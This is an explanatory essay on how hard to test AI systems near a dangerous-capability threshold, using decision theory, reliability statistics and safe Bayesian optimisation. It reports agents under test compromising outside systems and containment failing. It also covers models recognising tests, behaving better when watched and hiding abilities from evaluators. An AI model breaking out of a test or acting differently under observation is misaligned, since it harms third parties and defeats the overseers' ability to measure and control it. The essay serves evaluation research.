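# How Hard to Test an AI System That May Be Near a Dangerous Threshold

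## What another test can teach and what it can cost

Dangerous-capability testing checks, before an AI system goes into wide use, whether it can do things that would cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable systems run these tests, as do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system, what safeguards to put around it, and whether to train a more capable successor.

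Testing most AI systems takes little more than money and time. But when a system may have a dangerous ability, the test itself can cause harm. Evaluators who want to know whether an AI agent can break into networks have to let it try, and an agent with that ability may break into the wrong one. This happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing compromised another company's systems. Testing harder therefore helps evaluators learn more about where danger begins, but also makes them more likely to cause the harm they are testing for.

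The *threshold* is the level of capability above which a system could cause severe, irreversible harm. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, and treating it as a single level is a simplification. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington research institute, describes a "gate" beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. A well-equipped laboratory starts closer to the gate than a novice, so the same model can be harmless when the novice uses it and dangerous when the laboratory does. A *near-threshold system* is one that its developer cannot show to be either below or above the threshold.

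### Testing harder and scaling up

The developer of a near-threshold system can learn more by testing the existing system harder or by *scaling*, which means training a more capable system, with more computation or better methods, and seeing what it can do. The definition includes better methods because dangerous capabilities could appear with no increase in computation if algorithms improve, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

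Harder testing changes what evaluators know about a system but leaves the system roughly as it was. Scaling creates a new system, which may itself be above the threshold. Some of the danger comes before anyone has tested it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that merely training a powerful system with the wrong aims, and using it inside the company, could lead to a loss of control. Scaling is attractive as a way to learn because tests of today's model do not reliably predict what the next one can do, and evaluators can measure the next one directly once it exists.

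A developer can stop testing while training continues, or stop training while testing continues. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in the company's cybersecurity tests and a separate pause of several weeks in the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. The tests and the training resumed on different terms.

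Evaluators sometimes train a model further to bring out a dangerous ability, which leaves them with a more dangerous model than they started with. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues compare the more inventive work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology, where scientists give a virus new abilities to study them. They suggest that such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment of its own.

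### What makes a test more intense

*Test intensity* is how hard evaluators probe a system. It consists of the number of trials, the effort to draw out the system's abilities, the safeguards evaluators remove, and the realism of the setting.

Running more trials makes both a rare behaviour and a rare accident more likely to occur at least once. Anthropic notes that evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, the sort of behaviour that leads an agent to go beyond its task.

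*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's ability through prompting, tools and further training. It can greatly change a result. In one benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a class of software flaws. With better tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Giving a model more computation has a similar effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares tests that allow a model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes) with tests that allow 50 million. The larger allowance raises the estimated length of cyber task that the best current models can complete four times out of five from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Stopping at the smaller allowance therefore underestimates the model, but using the larger one puts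 a far more able agent to work in the test environment.

Safeguards block misuse but also hide a model's abilities, so evaluators often switch them off. OpenAI (2026) says that outside tests of its models used reduced safeguards in order to measure underlying capability. In the same tests at AISI, agents also had open internet access so that they could find their own tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. Together, these settings mean that a harmful action that a filter would have blocked in ordinary use could reach someone over the internet.

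Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with records of real use, and found signals of test-awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in the tests. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. For some harms, though, evaluators cannot make tests very realistic. Thorough studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

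All four components work the same way. A test produces evidence of danger by giving the system an opportunity to do something dangerous, and making it easier for the system to show an ability usually makes it easier to use that ability. But in the comparison of tests with real use, systems showed about as few signs of test-awareness in simulated deployments as in real traffic, which suggests that evaluators can make tests somewhat more realistic without connecting anything to the outside world. How much hazard comes with each unit of information depends on the design of the test, and a good part of the disagreement over testing is about how far better design can reduce that hazard.

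### What a test is worth

In decision theory, the standard measure of a test's benefit is the *value of information*, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves when the decision-maker knows the test's outcome before deciding. A test that could not change the decision has no value by this measure, even if its outcome is scientifically interesting.

Suppose a developer believes a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Going ahead, by releasing the system or scaling it further, gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. Refraining gives 0. The units are arbitrary because the decision depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss at a given probability of danger. Without a test, going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so the developer refrains and gets 0.

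Suppose the developer can run a test that detects 95 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, and goes ahead only if the system passes. The probability that the system is safe and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a gain of 10 in that case adds 8.1 to the expected result. The probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and a loss of 1,000 in that case subtracts 5. The expected result rises from 0 to 3.1, so the test is worth 3.1.

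In general, where the developer would refrain without a test and go ahead after a pass, the value is

V = (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − s)L

where p is the probability of danger, f the rate of false alarms, s the share of dangerous systems that the test detects, G the gain and L the loss. Where the formula gives a negative number the developer would refrain even after a pass, and V is zero. Doctors use the same arithmetic: *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out the expected worth of an imperfect tuberculosis test from the same ingredients. With false alarms held at 10 per cent, the example gives these values:

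| Dangerous systems detected | Value of the test | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | – |
| 95% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| 99.9% | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 100%, and no false alarms | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The bottom row shows perfect knowledge, which is worth 9, and no test can be worth more. That is 1.0 more than the 99.9 per cent test. Only 0.1 of the difference comes from catching the dangerous systems that test still misses. The other 0.9 comes from no longer holding back safe systems by mistake, so at that stage it is more useful to check the alarms than to search for more danger.

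The test in the top row has no value, even though it detects nine dangerous systems in ten, because it cannot change the developer's decision. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent, but with these stakes going ahead makes sense only below about 1 per cent (10 divided by 1,010). The developer would therefore refrain whether the system passed or failed. A test also has no value when the developer would go ahead whatever the result. In either case, if the test carries any hazard, running it is worse than not testing.

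### The price of the test itself

*Test hazard* is the probability that a test itself causes the harm, given that the system is dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) describes an extreme case, in which a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself ends with the model doing so. The paper also lists the leak of dangerous findings and the pressure that published results may put on rivals, but test hazard excludes these risks because they depend mostly on what evaluators share.

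Call this probability h. In the example, the system is dangerous one time in ten and the harm is a loss of 1,000, so the hazard adds an expected loss of about 0.1 × h × 1,000 = 100h. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because in a few of these cases the test would have missed the danger and the harm would have happened anyway.) The 95 per cent test is worth 3.1, so it is worth running only while h is below 3.1 per cent. Moving from 95 to 99 per cent detection adds 4.0, which justifies an increase in h of at most 4.0 percentage points. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent justifies an increase of at most 0.9 of a point.

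*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, derives a similar result for diagnostic tests that carry a risk for the patient. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one a doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and only between the two is the test worth its risk. For an AI system, danger takes the place of disease, and refraining takes the place of treatment. With a 95 per cent test and no hazard, testing then makes sense when the probability of danger is between about 0.1 and 15 per cent. A hazard of 1 per cent lowers the upper limit to 13 per cent, and a hazard of 3 per cent lowers it to just above 10. So as the hazard grows, testing first stops being worthwhile for the systems that look most dangerous, and the developer should refrain without testing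 them.

When the stakes are higher, a test must be both more accurate and safer. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the 95 and 99 per cent tests are worth nothing, because the developer would refrain even after a pass. The 99.9 per cent test is worth 7.1, but each percentage point of hazard now adds ten times as much expected loss, so the test is worth running only while h is below 0.71 per cent. For a catastrophic harm, the tests worth running are very accurate and very safe, which is a difficult combination because the usual way to make a test more accurate is to make it more intense.

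### When to stop

Testing should therefore stop when the next step would add more expected harm than value. This rule needs one refinement, because the early steps of a test programme may be worth nothing by themselves.

In the same example, with false alarms still at 10 per cent, suppose that a dangerous system shows its danger in one trial out of 100, independently each time. About 300 trials then detect 95 per cent of dangerous systems, 460 detect 99 per cent and 690 detect 99.9 per cent. After 250 clean trials the developer would still refrain, so those trials have no value on their own. Suppose also that each trial on a dangerous system has a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing the harm. A programme of 300 trials is then worth 3.1, but its expected harm is about 3.7, so an evaluator who considered nothing longer would never begin. A programme of 460 trials is worth 7.1, with an expected harm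 of about 5.6. At 690 trials, the expected harm of 8.3 again exceeds the value, which is 8.0. The best number of trials is about 440. The "next increment" therefore has to mean the best available continuation, which may be many trials long, and not just the next trial.

Those figures assume that nobody looks at the results until the last trial is over. If the evaluators check each trial and stop at the first sign of danger, a dangerous system in the 460-trial programme runs for only about 100 trials on average. The hazard falls by more than three-quarters, and the evaluators get the same information. This is a strong reason to monitor tests as they run, and both Anthropic and AISI moved towards doing so in 2026.

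Assuming that trials are independent overstates the value of repeated testing in another way. A system that recognises tests, or that can do harm in ways the evaluators do not detect, may pass the thousandth trial as easily as the first. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns against concluding from a simple model that enough tests can make the remaining harm arbitrarily small. If 2 per cent of dangerous systems would pass every trial of a given kind, detection cannot exceed 98 per cent and the value of the test cannot exceed 6.1. Beyond that point, more trials of the same kind add only hazard, and improving detection requires a different kind of test.

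Evaluators already use stopping rules, though for a different purpose. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that saves computation by ending a series of trials once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough, or once more data no longer change it. In AISI's experiments it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned trials. The rule does not account for hazard. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, because the purpose of the test may be to find a single rare success. This is statistically sound, but with a near-threshold system it means running the most trials in the cases where one success could itself be the accident.

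Putting hazard into the rule requires an estimate of h, and at present nobody has a good one. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations of AI agents and found none that releases all the data needed for the paper's estimation method. Hazards measured per action, per turn of conversation and per minute also cannot be compared until somebody fixes a common unit. And h changes as models improve. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that its evaluators had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The probability of danger, the 10 per cent in the example, is even more uncertain. The arithmetic shows which quantities matter and how they trade against each other, but different guesses can yield almost any amount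 of testing.

### Five positions

Much of the disagreement is over those guesses. Advocates of testing hard argue that a missed danger does far more harm than a mishap behind good containment. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds that the information is very valuable and that little is invested in getting it. A more cautious approach, which borrows its mathematics from safe Bayesian optimisation, lets developers advance only within the *safe set*, the settings that the data so far certify as safe with a stated probability. Another approach follows engineers who test bridges and pressure vessels. They apply a *proof load*, somewhat above the expected working load, once, and never push the structure to failure. Some researchers would rather not approach the threshold until they have predicted it from smaller models using *scaling laws*, fitted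 curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computation. Others would stop and wait before any irreversible step. They argue that later knowledge is useful only to people who still have a choice, and economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open *quasi-option value*.

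## The case for testing hard

If evaluators miss a dangerous ability, somebody else will come across it after release, when many copies are running and few people are watching for it. People often discover a system's unexpected abilities only after deployment, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda. This is partly because a released system handles far more tasks than its tests cover. If a system does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, 1,000 test runs have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, while a service that handles a million tasks a day will produce about ten cases on its first day.

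The strength of this argument depends on what the developer would do without the test. In the earlier example, the developer would not have released the system by default, and a test that detected 95 per cent of dangerous systems was worth 3.1. A developer under pressure from rivals may release by default instead. Releasing without the test had an expected value of −91, so the same test is worth 94.1 to this developer, and hardly any hazard from testing could outweigh that.

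It also matters where the harm happens. The example assumed the same loss of 1,000 in the laboratory and in the world. If evaluators could catch an accident early and limit the loss to 100, even a developer who refrains by default could accept a hazard of up to about 31 per cent, rather than 3.1 per cent. But early containment is least plausible for the harms that matter most, because a harm that spreads by itself and cannot be undone is little better if it starts in a laboratory.

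### How much weak testing misses

When evaluators fail to draw out an ability, their results look the same as results from a harmless system. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some agent tasks the elicitation method changed the results much more than the model version did.

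The most systematic recent evidence comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The average gain over the usual allowance varied greatly between subjects:

| Benchmark | Usual allowance (tokens) | Larger allowance | Gain in percentage points |
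|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The spread around the two large averages is nearly as wide as the averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain rose from 8.3 points to 15.5 when evaluators told the model whether each answer was right.

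None of those five benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, but the cybersecurity results in the same study come closer. Ten models attempted 71 exercises that required them to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the evaluators did not find the most these models could do. Newer models also made better use of high token limits, so a test with a fixed limit may understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate elicitation could achieve.

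Extra effort does not always help, as the medical results show, so evaluators need to know roughly how much is enough. One developer's safety framework matches the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the system, and includes further training and whatever tools would help most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this rule at 75 per cent, and asks the developer to specify what resources it assumes attackers have. Evaluators can use the rule to decide when to stop testing for misuse by a known kind of attacker, but not for harm that a system might do on its own, because there is then no attacker whose resources set the limit.

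Weak tests also rarely produce persuasive evidence. A high score on a biology quiz doesn't show whether a system could guide a novice through laboratory work, so managers are unlikely to halt a profitable project because of it. A harder test can justify a high-stakes decision, whether to halt the project or to continue it.

### How gaps in testing delay detection

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* turns this argument into a mathematical model. It places all dangers on one scale of severity, running from 0 to 10 in the illustrations, and gives each system a true level Y that nobody observes directly. Evaluators can rank their tests by the severity of the danger each one detects. Tests at level y have a sensitivity, written here as k(y), the rate at which they detect the capability they test for when a system has it. Tests above the system's true level always fail, so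 the model has no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test has succeeded.

Suppose the true level is 8. The estimate will be 5 or lower only if every test between 5 and 8 misses. In a thin slice of the scale with width dy, the tests miss with probability 1 − k(y)dy. Multiplying these probabilities over all the slices between y and Y gives

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ k(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

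When the sensitivity is the same everywhere, this becomes exp(−k(Y − y)). If k is 0.5, the evaluators have a 22 per cent chance of placing the level-8 system at 5 or below. If k is 2, the chance is about 0.25 per cent.

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level, Y. With constant sensitivity k, the estimate falls short by (1 − exp(−kY))/k on average, so even a good set of tests makes systems look somewhat safer than they are. The shortfall approaches 1/k as systems become more dangerous, so halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the error. (Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but by their formula it is zero or negative.)

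The table shows how this affects a threshold of 5 when the danger rises by one unit per period. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the paper's results. In the lower two rows, the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay, if detected | Average estimate when the true level is 10 |
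|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | below 0.01% | 0.5 periods | 9.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 periods | 8.0 |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | just under 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 periods | 5.4 |

The average delay hardly reflects the damage, and in the bottom row it is even shorter than with constant testing, because it includes only the crossings that evaluators detect. With weak tests above level 6, they detect a crossing either early or, quite often, never. Meanwhile, the estimate stays near the threshold as the true danger rises to the top of the scale. If the threshold lies beyond the point where good tests run out, the chance of missing the crossing can exceed 80 per cent.

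Testing only for the most severe dangers keeps evaluators from seeing the trend that leads to them. In the reverse case, where tests have a sensitivity of 0.1 up to level 6 and are strong above it, the average estimate is about 1 when the true level reaches 5. Good tests later on can still detect the crossing, about one period later than constant testing would. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also assume that a test that missed one system will miss the next in the same way, so repeating old tests does not reveal what they missed. Evaluators have to build new ones, and the later they start, the more they must spend in less time.

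The earlier example shows how much these gaps reduce the value of testing. If a dangerous system is at level 10 and there are no false alarms, testing with a sensitivity of 2 throughout is worth almost 9.0, close to the value of perfect knowledge. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it is worth 0.8. Both programmes that weaken above level 6 are worth nothing, because the developer would refrain even after a clean result.

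These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured k for a real set of tests, and the paper explains that this is hard because real tests raise false alarms, measure several kinds of danger at once, and miss more or less often as systems change. The model also includes a financial cost for sensitivity but no danger. It makes a good case for testing beyond the threshold as well as below it, but a system is most able to do harm in tests beyond the threshold.

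### What it costs to show that a harm is rare

A statistical objection goes deeper. Suppose evaluators want to show that a system causes a certain harm in fewer than a fraction r of trials, and plan to do so by running trials until they have seen enough without a harm. If the true rate were r and the trials were independent, the chance of n harmless trials in a row would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the evaluators need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

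(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. It takes about 300 harmless trials to show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and about 3 million to show that it occurs in fewer than one in a million.

Now suppose the true rate is r. The chance of at least one harm during the programme is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 95 per cent, and if the evaluators ran every trial, they should expect three harms. Asking for 99 per cent confidence raises the number of trials to 4.6/r and the chance of a harm to 99 per cent. The confidence evaluators demand always equals the chance that a system just at the limit will cause the harm during the tests meant to rule it out.

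The chance of a harm during the demonstration is lower for safer systems. It is 26 per cent if the true rate is a tenth of r, and 3 per cent if the true rate is a hundredth of r. The demonstration is therefore fairly safe only if the system is about a hundred times safer than the evaluators are trying to show, and they do not know beforehand whether it is.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered flight software that must not fail more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. Extrapolating from one debugging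 experiment, Butler and Finelli calculated that the last fault needing removal would alone take about 340,000 years to appear. Evaluators can save time by running AI trials in parallel and much faster than aircraft fly, but observing the harmful failure would still mean causing the harm.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer revises a starting belief as evidence arrives. An observer who has no particular starting belief and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run another t hours without one. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds on another billion. Somebody who sees no failures in 1,000 hours of testing and concludes that the system will probably last a million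 must have been nearly that confident in it before testing.

A repair can introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it did not. The same is true of retraining a model after a bad result. One solution Littlewood and Strigini discuss is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so separate protection was necessary. The equivalent for an AI test is containment that holds even when the system inside behaves badly.

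### Counting warnings instead of harms

Testing cannot establish extreme safety, but it can quickly rule out gross danger. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10 per cent have one in every 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it because the model might be one of the dangerous ones. If the first 300 flights pass without an accident, the risk falls to about 1 in 18,000 by Bayes' rule. Such doubts are realistic, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly assessments before operation were badly wrong. But if the model is a dangerous one, those 300 flights will probably include an accident, so evaluators of AI systems need to get their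 evidence before any harm occurs.

Evaluators can test for precursors, which are earlier and less harmful steps on the way to the harm. AISI's simulated attack *The Last Ones*, one of the cybersecurity tests that McFadyen and colleagues used, has 32 steps. Evaluators can watch a system complete twenty of them without damage to a real network if the containment holds, but it failed in some tests in 2026.

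The 3/r rule still sets the number of trials, but r is now the rate of warnings, and the danger depends on how many warnings a system gives per accident. In the earlier example, a dangerous system gave a warning in 1 trial out of 100 and caused the harm in 1 out of 8,000, or 80 warnings per accident. If evaluators stop at the first warning, the chance that the accident comes first is at most 1 in 81, however many trials they plan. With only eight warnings per accident, the limit would be 1 in 9. Stopping at the first warning is the best answer to the statistical objection, because evaluators can plan enough trials to be confident in the result without raising the risk of harm above that limit. They can lower the limit further by designing tests that make warnings more frequent without making accidents more frequent.

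The weak point is the connection between precursor and harm. If the harm can occur only after the precursor, 300 trials without the precursor show that the harm occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. To lower that bound to one in a million, evaluators need a separate argument that no more than one precursor in 10,000 leads to harm. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the same difficulty for self-driving cars, where near misses and moments when a human driver has to take over are easy to count, but their relation to accidents is uncertain. For a harm that has never happened, nobody has data on that relation.

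### Building confidence in stages

Bishop and colleagues also propose a way to use the absence of accidents without proving extreme safety in advance. The usual way to show that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver requires about 275 million miles without a fatality, which is the 3/r rule applied to roughly one death per 100 million miles. Their more modest goal is a high probability that the car will have no accident during a limited amount of further driving. If it has none, the limit is raised.

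The method starts from a prior probability P that the system is free of dangerous faults and will never cause the harm. For the case in which it does have faults, the method assumes whatever failure rate would make the conclusion most pessimistic. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period without an accident. The probability of a further clean period, k times as long as the past one, is then at least the minimum, over all x between 0 and 1, of

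[P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)x].

(Here k is a length of time, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity of tests.) A system with very frequent failures would already have revealed itself, and one with extremely rare failures will probably not fail soon. The most pessimistic case lies between them. These are the priors that the method requires:

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
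|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

Clean operation helps when the next stage is short. A developer who starts out 82 per cent sure that a system is safe can, after a period of clean operation, be 95 per cent sure that it will run for as long again without harm. When the next stage is long, clean operation adds almost nothing, so the developer must start out nearly as confident as they need to end up. In the running example, the developer starts out 90 per cent sure that the system is safe. The next stage can then be three times as long as all operation so far if the developer requires 95 per cent confidence that it will cause no harm, but only about 0.3 times as long if they require 99 per cent.

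These lengths are amounts of use, so a growing fleet uses them up sooner. With a constant number of cars, a multiple of 5 means one clean year supports five more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from nothing, that clean year supports only about a year and a half more. In one simulation, a fourfold jump in production after five years cut the remaining period from 7.2 years to 4.5. An AI company can increase a model's use much faster than a manufacturer can build cars, and could use up its margin within days.

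The method depends on conditions that a near-threshold system may not meet. The chance of harm must stay the same from one use to the next, future uses must resemble past ones, and there must have been no accident so far. If the system changes, evidence from earlier use no longer counts unless the developer can show that the change did not make the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work that extends the method to changed systems by assuming they have improved. That assumption is reasonable after a repair to a car's braking software, but after an AI system is scaled up, it is unclear whether the new system is at least as safe as the old one.

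Small stages also limit how often a harm can happen, but not how bad it is. A hundred cars can cause fewer crashes than a million. But an irreversible harm that needs only one copy of an AI system is as bad in the first stage as in the last. Building confidence in stages therefore works best for dangers that grow with the amount of use, such as ordinary misuse or frequent small errors.

### When the system recognises the test

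Both replies assume that a system behaves the same whether or not it is being observed, but there is growing evidence against this. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews research finding that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance. Models that spontaneously mention being in a test also refuse more harmful requests, which inflates their safety scores. That is a correlation, but in other experiments researchers altered the internal signals that represent being in a test, and the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed.

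*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available models, finds only a weak connection between recognising a test and behaving differently in it, although it examined the behavioural effect in depth in just one model. A developer who learns that a system recognises tests therefore has no good way to calculate how much to discount its clean results.

Even if few systems recognise precursor tests, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose again that 10 per cent of systems are dangerous, that safe systems always pass, and that one dangerous system in five recognises the tests and shows no warning. However many clean trials the evaluators run, the probability that the system is dangerous cannot fall below 0.02/0.92, or 2.2 per cent. With the stakes in the earlier example, going ahead makes sense only if that probability is below about 1 per cent. Clean results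 could justify going ahead only if fewer than 9 per cent of dangerous systems recognised the tests and showed no warning, and evaluators have no measurement of that share. In the detection model, recognition would appear as lower sensitivity at higher levels of danger, because more capable systems are better at hiding their abilities. The lower rows of the first detection table show this pattern, with estimates that look steady while the danger grows.

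Confidence in stages has some protection, because it relies on real use. But early stages usually involve closer monitoring than later ones, and less access to important systems. If a model behaves well because it detects the monitoring, the later stages are a different kind of use, and the calculation does not apply to them.

A very long run of clean tests may lower confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines an assessor who allows for the possibility that test results depend on one another. In some cases, the assessor's most cautious estimate of confidence rises with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. One possible explanation is that an extremely long clean run starts to look more like the same test repeated than like many separate pieces of evidence. However, *Demonstrating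 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows, for a simple nuclear protection system, that clean tests cannot reduce confidence if the assessor has a real prior belief that the system contains no faults, though confidence levels off short of certainty. Such a belief is plausible for a small safety device but much harder to defend for a large AI model.

Advocates of hard testing answer that models' recognition of tests is a reason to improve the tests, with more realistic settings and direct intervention in the models' internal signals. Some developers already try to suppress those signals during safety tests. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test of abilities from recognizing a test of safety. It finds that an intervention can reduce the overall rate of recognition while the part that matters for safety changes differently or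 stays the same. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, finding rare or hidden abilities that laboratory tests miss remains an open research problem.

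## The case for advancing only in steps certified as safe

Every trial in a hard testing programme adds to the chance of an accident. A more cautious developer would run a test only if earlier results showed, with a stated probability, that the test was safe. The developer would learn about the dangerous region from measurements taken outside it, and would move closer only as far as those measurements justified. The developer would choose the total risk at the start, and that total would not grow with the number of tests.

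Engineers face the same problem when they tune a machine by trial and error and a bad setting could wreck it. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of an unknown system while avoiding settings that may be unsafe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these methods. One application in the paper was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured patients, where a bad setting causes pain.

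### How SafeOpt chooses the next test

SafeOpt uses a safety function f that assigns a number to every possible setting x. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a known limit h. Here h is 0, so f(x) is the safety margin. Nobody knows f beforehand, and each test measures it at one setting, with some error.

SafeOpt estimates the margin at untested settings with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves in which nearby settings tend to have similar values. Suppose that before any tests the margin has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every setting. After one exact reading y, the estimate at a setting whose correlation with the tested one is ρ becomes ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2) and the reading is 2, the estimate at a distance of 0.5 is 1.76, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance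 of 1 it is 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves a margin of 0.82 at the nearer setting, which is probably safe, and −0.38 at the farther one, which may not be.

SafeOpt also needs a limit on how fast the margin can change, called the *Lipschitz constant*, L. The margins of two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. If one setting has a margin of at least 0.6, every setting within a distance of 0.6/L must be safe.

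The search begins from a starting safe set, which contains at least one setting that the engineers already know to be safe. One round then goes as follows:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the margin at every setting, and keep only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals, so that no interval ever widens.
2. Certify each setting x′ for which some setting x in the current safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ 0, where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval at x.
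3. Find the *expanders*, the certified settings where a result at the top of the interval would certify at least one new setting.
4. Find the *maximisers*, the certified settings that could still be the best, because the top of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
5. Test the expander or maximiser with the widest interval, and update the Gaussian process with the result.

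In the original algorithm, one function measures both safety and performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use a separate function for each, which suits AI better because the most useful system is rarely the one with the largest safety margin. In one experiment, they tuned a small drone's controller over 30 trials without trying an unsafe setting. In another, the same search without its safety limits eventually tried an unsafe setting.

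### What the guarantee requires

The user of SafeOpt chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of rounds, finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. If δ is 1 per cent, the chance of any unsafe test in the whole search is at most 1 per cent.

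The proof depends on all of these assumptions:

- There are finitely many settings, and every setting in the starting set really is safe.
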